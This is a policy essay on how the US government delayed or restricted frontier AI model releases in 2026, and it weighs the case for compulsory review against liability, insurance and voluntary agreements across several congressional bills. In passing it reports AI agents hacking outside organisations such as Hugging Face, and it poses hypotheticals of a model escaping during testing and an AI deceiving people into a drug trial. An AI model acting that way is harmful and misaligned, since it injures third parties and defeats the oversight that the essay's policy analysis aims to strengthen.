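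In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a source said the government had given OpenAI the green light. A White House official disputed this, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". The White House maintained that it had neither approved nor disapproved the release, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*.

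None of these reports mentions a threat against OpenAI, but the company had just seen what happened when Anthropic refused. Altman told staff that a limited preview was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible, according to The Information. He could have said this because OpenAI valued the extra testing or because it feared a letter from Lutnick.

There is some evidence that OpenAI would probably have been cautious without government involvement, but would not have chosen to let officials vet its customers. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI gave its uncertainty about the model's hacking ability as a reason for a phased release, and it planned two more weeks of testing by people before the full launch. It also objected to this kind of government access becoming "the long-term default".

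OpenAI had no published criteria to meet and even less to challenge than Anthropic. A court could examine Lutnick's letter and the laws he cited, but OpenAI had received only a request. If the government neither required nor granted permission, OpenAI had no decision to appeal.

| Model | What the government did | Legal basis | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Commerce required a licence for access by foreign nationals | Export Control Reform Act and export regulations | 19 days without public access, 12 June to 1 July |
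| Mythos 5 | Commerce imposed the same requirement in the same letter | The same | 14 days for approved US organisations; 18 days until Commerce lifted the remaining controls |
| GPT-5.6 | Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the first release | None; this was a request | 13 days from preview to public release, 26 June to 9 July |

People often describe the Anthropic case as a two-week standoff, as in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), but the public went without Fable 5 for nearly three weeks. The government may not have caused all 13 days of the delay to GPT-5.6, since OpenAI might have spent some of that time testing anyway.

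### Ball's argument and the administration's answer

Ball, then a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, published *What Should Be Done* (2026) on the think tank's website the day OpenAI's preview began. He recalled arguing, when Trump signed the June order, that its supposedly voluntary programme was really a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". He wrote that the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 had proved him right. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, an online commentary from early June, had made much the same prediction, on the ground that any developer with a relevant model would know better than to decline.

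Ball's main complaint was that nobody knew what a developer had to do to get a licence. In his view, even officials did not know which precautions would make them comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos. He added, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, that developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. That helps explain why a mere request can be so effective, since a few weeks of uncertainty will hurt a developer even without a ban.

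Ball supported some oversight. He wanted the government to certify private auditors, who would check each developer against its own safety framework, according to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*. He was about to join OpenAI, which stood to gain from faster releases, though he stressed that the views were his own. His new job matters less because most of the facts he relied on are public, so readers don't have to take his word for them.

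The administration answers that the June order rules out mandatory licensing, that testing is voluntary, and that companies decide when to release their models. It could add that the letter to Anthropic was a separate matter, because a government can use export law against one product it considers dangerous without licensing the whole industry.

That answer became harder to accept the day after the letter to Anthropic, when Axios quoted an administration official as saying that any model at Mythos's level or above would need to go through the administration so that the government could first harden its own systems. The official was describing a general requirement, which companies had good reason to take seriously.

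Ball is more convincing about the effect than about the cause. In June 2026 a developer with a model this capable could not expect to release it against the government's wishes. But the June order did not give officials the power to block a release. Lutnick relied on a 2018 law, and OpenAI agreed to the limited preview before the order's framework existed. If Trump revoked the order, the Commerce Secretary could still send the same kind of letter.

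The framework, due on 1 August, could have addressed some of Ball's complaints by making the process more regular. But the order keeps the hacking benchmark classified, and officials share its results with developers only "as appropriate", so a developer may still not know what its model has to do to pass.

Passing a review may not protect a developer either. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, pointed out that the government had reviewed Fable before its launch and still disabled it after another company complained. Under an approval regime, a developer that waits normally gets permission it can rely on, whereas Anthropic knew only that the government had not objected.

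### The same delay, by statute and by telephone

People often compare a review board with a system in which developers release models whenever they like, but since June 2026 that has not been the only comparison worth making. Suppose Alder has Alder-3 ready for release on 1 October, but the government makes it wait until 29 October.

In one version, a statute imposes the delay. Any model that scores above a published level on a named hacking test must wait four weeks while a board examines it. Alder ran the test during training, so it has known for months that it would have to wait. The board publishes its reasons, and Alder can appeal. Birch, a rival, must also wait if its model scores above that level.

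In the other version, an official calls Alder on 30 September and asks it to hold the model back for now. He cites no law and gives no end date. Alder remembers what happened to the last company that refused, so it agrees. Four weeks later he calls again and says the government has no objection to the release.

Several objections to a board apply equally to the telephone call, so they may be good reasons to oppose any delay but not to prefer the call. Either way, a four-week delay means that Alder loses sales, foreign developers gain time to catch up, and banks and hospitals wait longer for a tool that could find flaws in their software. The officials who examine Alder-3 may also miss a real danger or overreact to a minor one in either case.

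Other objections apply only to the statute. Every developer above the threshold has to run the test and file the results, even if its model is harmless, whereas the official burdens only the companies he calls. A developer that knows the test can adjust a model to score just under the cutoff, and the cutoff may soon be out of date.

Officials who rely on phone calls can also act on a report the day after they hear of it, as they did with Amazon's. Had that report revealed a serious danger, a fixed four-week procedure would have been too slow. I think a fair statute would need an emergency power for such cases, but it could also set criteria for using that power and provide a right of appeal.

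Some objections apply only to the call. Alder can't plan for a delay it learns about the night before. It also doesn't know on the first day that the delay will last four weeks, so it has to prepare for a longer one, and the four weeks do it more harm than if it had known the length. It can't tell whether Birch got a call, and it has no written decision to challenge in court. Voters can't judge the decision either, because the official can deny having made one. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called export control the "least answerable instrument" the administration had, but a telephone call is even less answerable.

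Favouritism is possible under either voluntary review or a government board. When Lutnick sent his letter, Anthropic was already fighting the administration in court over a Pentagon blacklisting, so people suspected a grudge, fairly or not. A president who controlled a board could also use it to settle scores. But if the board published its criteria and gave written reasons, Alder could compare its treatment with Birch's and show a judge the difference.

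A statute would deal with the objections to the telephone call only if it also limited the government's power to make such calls. Otherwise the board could clear Alder-3 on 29 October and the Commerce Secretary could restrict it the next day. Congress could prevent that by barring restrictions on a cleared model unless new evidence of danger appears. It could also limit the use of export law against AI models without creating a board, which would suit those who object to both kinds of delay.

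## The case for making review compulsory

The main argument for a law that makes review compulsory concerns the incentives of developers, so it doesn't depend on how officials behaved in June 2026. It has four premises:

1. A dangerous model can harm people who are not the developer's customers.
2. Competition rewards a developer that skips review or cuts it short.
3. Outsiders can't see the risk well enough to put pressure on the developer.
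4. Payment after the fact can't cover the largest harms.

If these claims are true, developers will agree to less review than the public needs. This is an argument for compulsory testing, but a power to refuse release needs further justification.

### Harm to people who are not customers

Developers have a commercial reason to fix faults that hurt their own customers, who can cancel their subscriptions. That reason is weaker when the people harmed are not customers, such as patients at a hospital whose computers a criminal uses a model to attack.

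Suppose another month of testing would cost Alder $50 million and prevent an average of $200 million in harm. Alder would bear only $20 million of that harm, through lawsuits and lost customers. Economists call the other $180 million an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction. The testing is well worth doing overall, but Alder would lose $30 million by doing it.

Even some opponents of approval rules accept this premise. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, who prefers lawsuits, treats these external risks as the core policy problem of frontier AI (Weil, *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, 2024). *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. OpenAI's agents have since hacked Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI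 ran them.

People disagree mainly about how large the expected harm is. Someone who thinks a serious attack is very unlikely will put it far below $200 million. A model can also benefit people who never use it, for example by finding software flaws, and those people lose out if it is released late. Weil responds that governments should subsidise such benefits directly and still make developers bear the risks.

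### Competition between two developers

Suppose Alder and Birch each have a model ready and must decide whether to put it through review. The table gives their profits, with Alder's first.

| | Birch reviews | Birch skips |
|---|---|---|
| Alder reviews | 10, 10 | 6, 12 |
| Alder skips | 12, 6 | 7, 7 |

If Birch reviews, Alder earns 10 by reviewing and 12 by skipping, because skipping lets it reach customers first. If Birch skips, Alder earns 6 by reviewing and 7 by skipping. Alder therefore earns more by skipping whether or not Birch reviews, and the same is true for Birch. Both skip and earn 7, although each would have earned 10 if both had reviewed. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise from Birch to review doesn't solve it, because Alder would still earn more by skipping even if it believed the promise.

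Suppose a law fines developers 3 for releasing a model without review. A developer that skips review while the other reviews now earns 9 instead of 12, less than the 10 it would earn by reviewing. If both skip, each earns 4, and either could earn 6 by reviewing. Both therefore review and earn 10 each, more than they earned without the law.

Any fine above 2 would work if the authority caught every violation, but the fine would have to be above 4 if the authority caught only half. California's maximum fine of $1 million under SB 53 is probably too small to change such a decision by a company with revenue above $500 million.

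The same reasoning applies after a model fails a test. If the choice in the table is whether to hold that model back, each developer again does better by releasing it. A law that required only testing would leave this incentive unchanged, which is the best reason to add some power to stop a release.

How well the table fits the industry depends on how realistic the 12 is. A company gains from skipping review only if review delays the release, so it may gain very little if the review runs while engineers are still finishing the model. Trout thinks that competition distorts companies' choices, and cites press reports that leading developers rushed tests for dangerous abilities or ran them after release. Trout also cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have more priority. The press reports are more relevant to review than the survey, since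 researchers could want more safety research even if companies tested everything properly.

As the number of developers grows, so does the chance that one of them releases a dangerous model by mistake, even if they all mean well. Suppose five developers each have a model that is too dangerous to release, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging its model safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one releases its model is about 23 percent. Trout discusses this problem as the "unilateralist's curse". A second opinion might catch an honest mistake that a fine would not prevent.

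### What could sustain review without a rule

Alder and Birch will each release more than one model. Suppose each keeps reviewing until the other skips a review, then stops for good. If Alder skips review now, it gains 2 in this round but loses 3 in every later round, because both then earn 7 instead of 10. Alder will keep reviewing if it values each round at least 40 percent as much as the one before.

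This works less well if Birch is slow to notice. If Alder can skip twice before Birch finds out, the figure rises to about 63 percent. It also fails if Alder thinks the present round will decide the whole contest, because Alder then has little reason to worry about how Birch will treat it later. Trout notes that industry leaders often describe the race to build human-level AI this way and seem to believe it.

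Reputation can replace a fine if skipping review would cost Alder more than 2 in lost customers, staff or investment, but only if people know that Alder skipped it. Customers can judge a model's everyday reliability from public benchmarks and their own experience, but they can't judge how well its safeguards would hold up against a skilled terrorist.

Developers also share a reputation. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, every American operator suffered from the public reaction. The operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades plants, and Trout considers it an unusually effective case of self-regulation. But they set it up only after the accident, and it was backed by a federal regulator that could revoke licences. The institute once got a plant owner's chief executive removed by leaking damaging information to that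 regulator.

Customer demand encourages testing for some risks more than others. A bank may refuse to buy a model that no outsider has tested, and a developer that wants the bank's business will then arrange a test. But the bank cares mostly about errors that would hurt it. Safeguards against weapons or hacking can even make a product worse for honest customers, as when Anthropic's new filter in June blocked more harmless coding requests.

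### Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation

The law could let victims sue after a model causes harm, instead of requiring review in advance. If Alder expected to pay for all the harm it caused, it would do the month of testing without being told to. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983, published 1984) compares the two approaches on four factors. It covers accidents in general, but the factors apply quite naturally to AI models.

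If a company understands its risks better than officials do, liability lets it use that knowledge, while officials may write the wrong rules. Alder's engineers know far more about Alder-3 than any regulator does. But the government knows more about some dangers, such as those involving secret details of weapons, and it can compare models from several companies. On balance, these differences in knowledge favour liability for ordinary faults, but much less clearly for weapons and attacks on infrastructure.

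A company can't lose more than it has, so it has too little reason to prevent harm that would cost more than it could pay. Trout considered which companies could pay a bill of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it, but several start-ups would probably go bankrupt. Trout was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both grown since then.

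The worst cases would cost far more than $20 billion. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes a system that kills a million people, which would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. Beyond that point, the company has no financial reason to care whether the harm gets worse. This supports the fourth premise for catastrophes, but the largest developers can pay for a loss of a few billion dollars.

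**The company might escape a lawsuit.** A hospital may never learn that its attackers used Alder-3. If it does, it has to show that Alder was at fault and that the attack would not have happened anyway. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI companies disclose too little about their tests and safeguards for outsiders to verify safety claims or establish liability. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), developers also use contracts to pass liability on to smaller firms that have little ability to test the underlying model.

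Courts can raise damages to partly make up for the cases in which developers escape liability. If a developer has to pay in only one of four cases, damages of four times the harm give it the right incentive, according to a formula in Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2008). But a company that can barely pay for the harm once can't pay for it four times over. The chance that developers escape liability therefore favours review before release, and more strongly for larger harms.

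**Administrative costs.** Liability has the advantage that courts have work to do only after someone suffers harm, while a reviewer has to examine harmless models too. But lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that legal and other costs come to at least a dollar for every dollar a victim receives. The saving from avoiding review would also be fairly small for frontier models, because only a few companies build them, whereas millions of people drive cars.

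Together, these factors favour liability for common, moderate harms that victims can trace, and regulation for rare, enormous ones. Shavell similarly judged existing law broadly sensible in regulating serious hazards to health and the environment while leaving typical accidents mainly to the courts. His 1984 paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that using both liability and regulation is generally better than relying on either alone, because regulators lack knowledge and companies may escape payment. Creating a board would therefore be a poor reason to shield developers from lawsuits.

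### The strongest case for liability and insurance

Weil thinks that liability should be the main safeguard even against catastrophes. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, so no regulator can write rules that would ensure safety. A developer that follows a rulebook has no reason to look for better methods. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for any harm it caused, even if it had taken reasonable care, so it would keep looking. Courts also wouldn't have to decide what reasonable care means for a new technology.

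Weil proposes punishing near misses to deal with harms too large for anyone to compensate. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them each suffer $100,000 in harm. Ordinary damages come to $10 million. Suppose the court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each victim would get another $20 million. The developer would then pay for the risk before any catastrophe, when it still had the money.

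Weil would also require developers to buy insurance, with more coverage for models that could be more dangerous. Insurers would want evidence of safety before selling a policy, and a developer that could neither get a policy nor raise enough money to cover itself could not deploy the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) adopts part of this approach in a template for state laws that would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm from frontier models.

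This is a serious alternative to a board. It gives developers a reason to stay careful after release, and a court judges a system that has already failed, while a reviewer has to predict failure. But the near-miss scheme requires the court to guess a tiny probability. If the court had put the risk at 0.02 percent, the extra damages would have fallen from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil replies that regulators have to make similar guesses with less information. That is true, but a reviewer who sees a model break into a well-defended network can ask for better safeguards without estimating the danger in dollars.

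Weil also admits that American courts usually require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and that they dislike awards many times larger than the harm. In his example the award is 200 times the harm, so legislatures would probably have to change the law. He adds that the scheme works only if near misses happen before the catastrophe.

Insurance against cyberattacks has a mixed record. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, found that insurers had poor data, relied on questionnaires and mostly set premiums by a company's revenue or industry. Companies with better security often didn't pay less. Insurers also failed to foresee a surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020, and then doubled or tripled many premiums. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* is more favourable and credits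 nervous insurers with making protections such as multi-factor authentication standard.

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, thinks insurers could do better if the law required developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single specialised insurer they owned jointly. Such an insurer would have no stake in which developer won the AI race. But existing policies almost certainly exclude attacks on critical infrastructure and warlike acts, so this market would have to be built nearly from nothing.

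Compulsory insurance also resembles a review board. If Alder can't release Alder-3 until an insurer accepts the risk, the insurer decides whether the model comes out. Weil concedes that requiring insurance is partly regulation in advance. People who object to any compulsory check before release should object to this one too, but those who mainly distrust government officials may prefer it to a government board.

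### Voluntary agreements and the threat of a rule

Companies often agree to do more than their immediate interests would suggest. The economists Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli offered an explanation in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). In their model, a regulator bargains with a polluting company while both know that the legislature may impose a rule. The company agrees in order to avoid the risk of a worse outcome under the rule, so what it will accept depends on how likely and how costly the rule is.

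Suppose a compulsory review would cost Alder 10, and Alder thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Congress will require one. Alder will then accept voluntary testing that costs up to 5. If flexible scheduling halves the cost of the same tests, Alder will accept all of them without a law. If the chance of a law falls to 10 percent, Alder will accept only testing that costs up to 1. If it falls to zero, Alder will do only the testing it finds worthwhile for its own reasons.

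Companies may accept voluntary review because they expect a law if they refuse, so the success of a voluntary agreement doesn't show that the threat of a law was unnecessary. People who support voluntary review but want Congress to permanently rule out binding standards may be asking it to remove the reason companies agreed. Developers would probably continue some testing because they learn from it, but they would have less reason to accept the expensive parts.

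The events of September 2026 fit this theory. On 15 September, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that senators were considering a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Two weeks later, six companies signed the Joint Commitment. They also faced public anger about hacking by their agents, so it is hard to tell how much the Senate influenced their decision.

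Later models of pollution agreements add complications. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) found that when a whole industry faces the threat of regulation, some firms still have reason to join an agreement even though others can benefit without joining. In *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003), the players can influence the chance of a law, so a company may spend money on making the law less likely as well as on complying. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) suggests that governments may turn to weak agreements because political opposition has already blocked anything stronger.

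All these models concern pollution, which a regulator can usually measure. Measuring how much a test has reduced the danger from an AI model is much harder. A developer under threat may therefore offer whatever looks most like safety, such as a committee or a published plan.

### The letter to the Senate

On 16 September 2026, the day after the Reuters report, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026), whose signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Cause, the Future of Life Institute and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They asked Congress to let the government, not the companies, set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards". They also asked for compulsory independent audits, more examination of models before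 deployment, and freedom for states to go further.

Congress could meet the signatories' demands by setting standards, requiring audits and punishing violations. They did not ask for a board or for a rule that every model needs approval. They acknowledged that companies had made progress through voluntary agreements, but said that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". They cited the summer's incidents with AI agents and accounts from whistleblowers. This evidence shows that companies' own controls had failed, but not that compulsory audits would have caught the failures.

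Opponents can reply, with some justification, that a few large companies under intense public scrutiny already behave as if such rules bound them. The main American developers let CAISI test their models, and OpenAI halted a rollout in September without being ordered to. Because there are so few companies, each can also watch the others fairly closely, which makes cooperation like that between Alder and Birch easier to sustain.

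But the reply is strongest for the companies and moments that attract the most attention. Outsiders could confirm only about half of what companies had promised the White House in 2023. A lesser-known developer can gain by skipping steps the leaders take. Even a leader under scrutiny may do less than a rule would require, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-5.5 without waiting for British testers to confirm its final safeguards.

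## What a review board would do: the designs on offer

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious frontier AI bills. Senate negotiators, two developers, White House officials and a group of academics had worked on other designs. Most of the designs would let a developer release a model unless someone blocked the release. The differences are easier to see by following one model through each design.

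Alder-3, the model from the earlier example, is good at finding software flaws but has imperfect safeguards. Suppose Alder trained it with 3 × 10^26 operations and wants to release it on 1 October. Over the past three years, Alder has earned $6 billion in revenue and spent $12 billion on AI development. Its rival Birch has earned $800 million and spent $4 billion, and has a model of the same size with the same abilities and imperfect safeguards.

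Hashim and colleagues found that the three bills share a structure. Each would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up evaluations and would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The bills differ in who does the testing and in whether Alder has to wait for an answer.

### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a press release that Targeted News Service carried. Under the bill, Alder could not release Alder-3 on 1 October unless the government had approved it. Independent verification organizations would test the model.

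This is licensing in the strict sense, and it applies to each model.

Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. The wait might well feel the same to a developer in OpenAI's position in June, though a statute would give the developer a decision to challenge.

Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, argued that Congress had let social media companies regulate themselves and should not repeat the mistake. He called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard, and wanted a law requiring them at every company. That is a good argument for compulsory monitoring, but it doesn't explain why a model should need approval, because monitors could also report to an authority that had only the power to stop a release.

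The case for requiring approval depends on what happens when officials are slow or overworked. Suppose the board can finish ten reviews a year and developers submit fifteen models. If the board must approve each model before release, five are still waiting at the end of the first year, and the queue grows by five every year after that. If developers can release a model when the board doesn't respond in time, there is no queue, but five models a year come out without a review. People who fear a dangerous release more than a late one will prefer to require approval.

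The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raised this problem about another blueprint with a pre-release gate. It concluded that the gate would have real force only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It also questioned the blueprint's reliance on private assessors, an industry that would have to start from nothing. Government testers might be faster and more independent, since they would have only about five frontier developers to cover. The same doubt applies to MONITOR's verification organizations.

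### The SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act would use government testers. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft in early December. Maloy is a Republican and the other two are Democrats, so this is the only one of the three bills with formal support from both parties.

Government evaluators would work inside Alder and test Alder-3 before Alder deployed it to customers or its own staff. If Alder's engineers wanted to use the model for their own research in July, the evaluators would have to test it by then.

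The model would have to meet the government's safety standards. Suppose one standard required safeguards against hacking requests to withstand expert testers for 40 hours, and the evaluators got past Alder-3's safeguards in six hours. The Commerce Secretary could then block the release if the model seemed unacceptably dangerous, but Alder would at least know what it had to fix.

The bill is closest to a stop order, since the Secretary can block a release. But Alder-3 would have to be tested before release, so a slow test would delay it even if nobody objected. The difference between SAFE and MONITOR is therefore smaller in practice than in law.

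SAFE also goes beyond reviewing finished models. CAISI could require a developer to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources it puts into new models, and to maintain a given level of human oversight. For example, it might have Alder limit the computing power it uses for Alder-4, or keep its engineers checking the changes that Alder-3 makes to training code. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Someone who opposes these limits could still support the testing, and Congress could easily pass either without the other.

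Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models took against third parties. If Alder-3 broke into a hospital's network during a test, the hospital could make Alder pay without first relying on a regulator. The Institute for Security and Technology found liability the hardest part of its blueprint to define, because someone still had to turn a single principle into a workable standard.

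SAFE's weak point is the 18-month wait before most of its measures start. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, so during that wait the Secretary could halt Alder's model without the new testing system to inform the decision. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs described the emergency power as a targeted one for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". She also said that violations would bring civil penalties and that states could adopt stronger protections.

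In 2025, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a compulsory testing programme in the Energy Department, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers above a computing threshold would have to submit their models for testing before putting them on the market. This is weaker than requiring approval, because a developer can comply whatever the test result.

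### The FRONTIER Act of July

The FRONTIER Act has two versions that differ in important ways. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the July version, H.R. 9925, with five cosponsors, including Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan later produced a revised version without him.

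The July bill keeps the core of a much larger earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, but drops its sections on the workforce, cybersecurity and research. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary, called the bill "a visibility bill at heart" with "a big stick attached". The visibility comes from reports and audits, and the stick is an emergency power to stop a model.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires more of larger companies. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on it by the time of release, including any tests for catastrophic risk and their results, and must report serious incidents within 72 hours. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor each year to check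 that it does.

A "very large" developer has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. It must retain a licensed verification organization for continuous assessment. This rule covers Alder but not Birch, so no verification organization has to assess Birch's model, even though it is as dangerous as Alder-3.

Large developers must also register with the Commerce Department, and may not develop or operate a frontier model without a current registration. This resembles a licence for developers, but they need to list only names, addresses, contacts and owners, and the bill gives officials no grounds for rejecting a complete form.

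The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official, could raise the computing threshold by regulation but not lower it. If Birch learned to build an equally capable model with 9 × 10^25 operations, neither the reporting rules nor the emergency power would cover the model until Congress changed the law.

Alder can release Alder-3 on 1 October without asking anyone. The bill requires no outside test of the model before release and sets no waiting period. The verification organization must report at least every six months, but its schedule need not match Alder's releases. If it reported in August, its next regular report might come in February, four months after customers got the model.

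The organization might examine Alder-3 sooner. If it decides that a model's new capabilities have overturned its earlier findings, it must report this within seven days. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time. These rules will help if someone notices the problem, but neither requires anyone to examine Alder-3 before customers use it.

The organization judges whether Alder has reduced the catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Suppose Alder-3 would bring $2 billion in benefits, but its weak safeguards leave a 1 percent chance that it enables an attack that costs $100 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion, so the model passes. If another assessor puts the chance at 3 percent, the expected harm is $3 billion and the model fails. Nobody can estimate such probabilities precisely enough to distinguish 1 percent from 3 percent, so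 the decision depends largely on who makes the estimate.

If the organization recommends changes, Alder has 14 days to describe what it will do about them. The organization then has seven days to judge whether that is enough. The bill sets no specific penalty for declining to make the changes, but it directs the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might cover such a refusal.

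**The emergency order.** Only the Commerce Secretary can stop Alder-3. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but does not need the Under Secretary's agreement. A verification organization that finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act without a referral, and the bill sets no deadline for acting on one.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A thousand separate ransomware attacks that cost $5 million each would not count, although together they would cost $5 billion. "Imminent" means that such a risk is present or impending, so the Secretary would have to show only that the risk of an attack already existed, not that an attack was about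 to happen.

The definition would also have mattered in Anthropic's dispute with the government in June. Anthropic argued in its defence that many weaker models could find the same flaws that Fable 5 could. The July bill covers help with a weapon only if that help is "not publicly available", which seems to favour Anthropic. But another clause excludes publicly accessible information only if it comes from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A court would have to decide how the two clauses apply together.

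Suppose the Secretary decides on 5 October that Alder-3 must be taken down. Normally Alder would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, but if the danger is too urgent, the Secretary can skip this step and explain why in writing. The dates below assume that everyone takes as long as the bill allows.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 5 October | The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once |
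| 15 October | Last day for Alder to ask for a hearing |
| 14 November | Last day for the Secretary to rule on Alder's case |
| 19 November | The provisional order ends after 45 days unless the Secretary makes it final |
| 17 February | The final order ends after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it |

At the hearing, the Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order. But the Secretary can also appoint the hearing officer, so Alder is appealing to the same office that issued the order. If the Secretary never rules, the bill doesn't allow a final order, and the model is no longer restricted once the provisional order ends on 19 November. A final order can be renewed any number of times, but each renewal needs a new written finding based on the facts at the time.

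Alder can go to court only after the order becomes final, unless it argues that the law itself is unconstitutional. A federal court in Washington, D.C. would then decide whether the Secretary had acted lawfully and with adequate reasons. It would not decide again whether Alder-3 was dangerous. The public went without Fable 5 for 19 days in June, so a similar case could be over within the 45-day period, before any judge considered the evidence.

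Even so, Alder would be better off than Anthropic was. An order would have to describe the danger, state what would end the restriction, and list any corrective action that could remove the risk. Congress would get a copy within three days. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

The July bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This is meant to prevent a repeat of what happened in June, when the Commerce Department turned to export law. A developer could sue over a restriction imposed in any other way.

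The rule has a gap, because it applies only when catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the reason for limiting a model. An official who wanted to keep a model from foreign intelligence services could say that the concern was espionage and use export law as before. The rule would also do little about informal requests, such as a telephone call. It covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model, which is broad enough to include such requests, but a developer that agreed to one out of fear would be unlikely to sue the officials it was afraid of.

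Open-weight models are harder to control. An order would cover modified versions of Alder-3 and later models trained largely on its outputs, but it would bind only Alder, its affiliates, and people who knowingly act in concert with them. It would not bind a stranger who had downloaded the weights before the order and was working alone.

### The revised FRONTIER Act

The July bill would bar states from placing new obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the kind of law the ban is meant to cover. States could still regulate how businesses use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases.

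The revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three current bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards. It still relies on verification organizations and lets the government block dangerous models. Obernolte does not formally support it, but Trahan has said the two are still talking.

If Illinois required an outside evaluation that federal law did not, Alder would have to comply under the revised bill but not under the July bill. A developer that wants a single national rule therefore has a reason to prefer the July bill, even if it dislikes the emergency power. Someone who thinks the federal rules are too weak would clearly prefer the revised bill. The 45-day and 90-day limits come from the July text, so they can't be assumed to apply under Trahan's revision.

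### The Senate draft and Anthropic's draft

In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would impose a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Under the bill, Alder could release Alder-3 on 1 October, but it would have to prove on demand that it had taken reasonable steps to prevent harm. The government could block Alder-3 if it judged the model unsafe.

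A duty of care can adapt to new dangers without a new regulation. If a new kind of attack appears in August, the reasonable steps required of Alder in October include guarding against it. But Alder has to guess what officials will consider reasonable. SAFE's written standards would give it a clearer target, though officials would have to keep revising them.

On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a government licence. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic later called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

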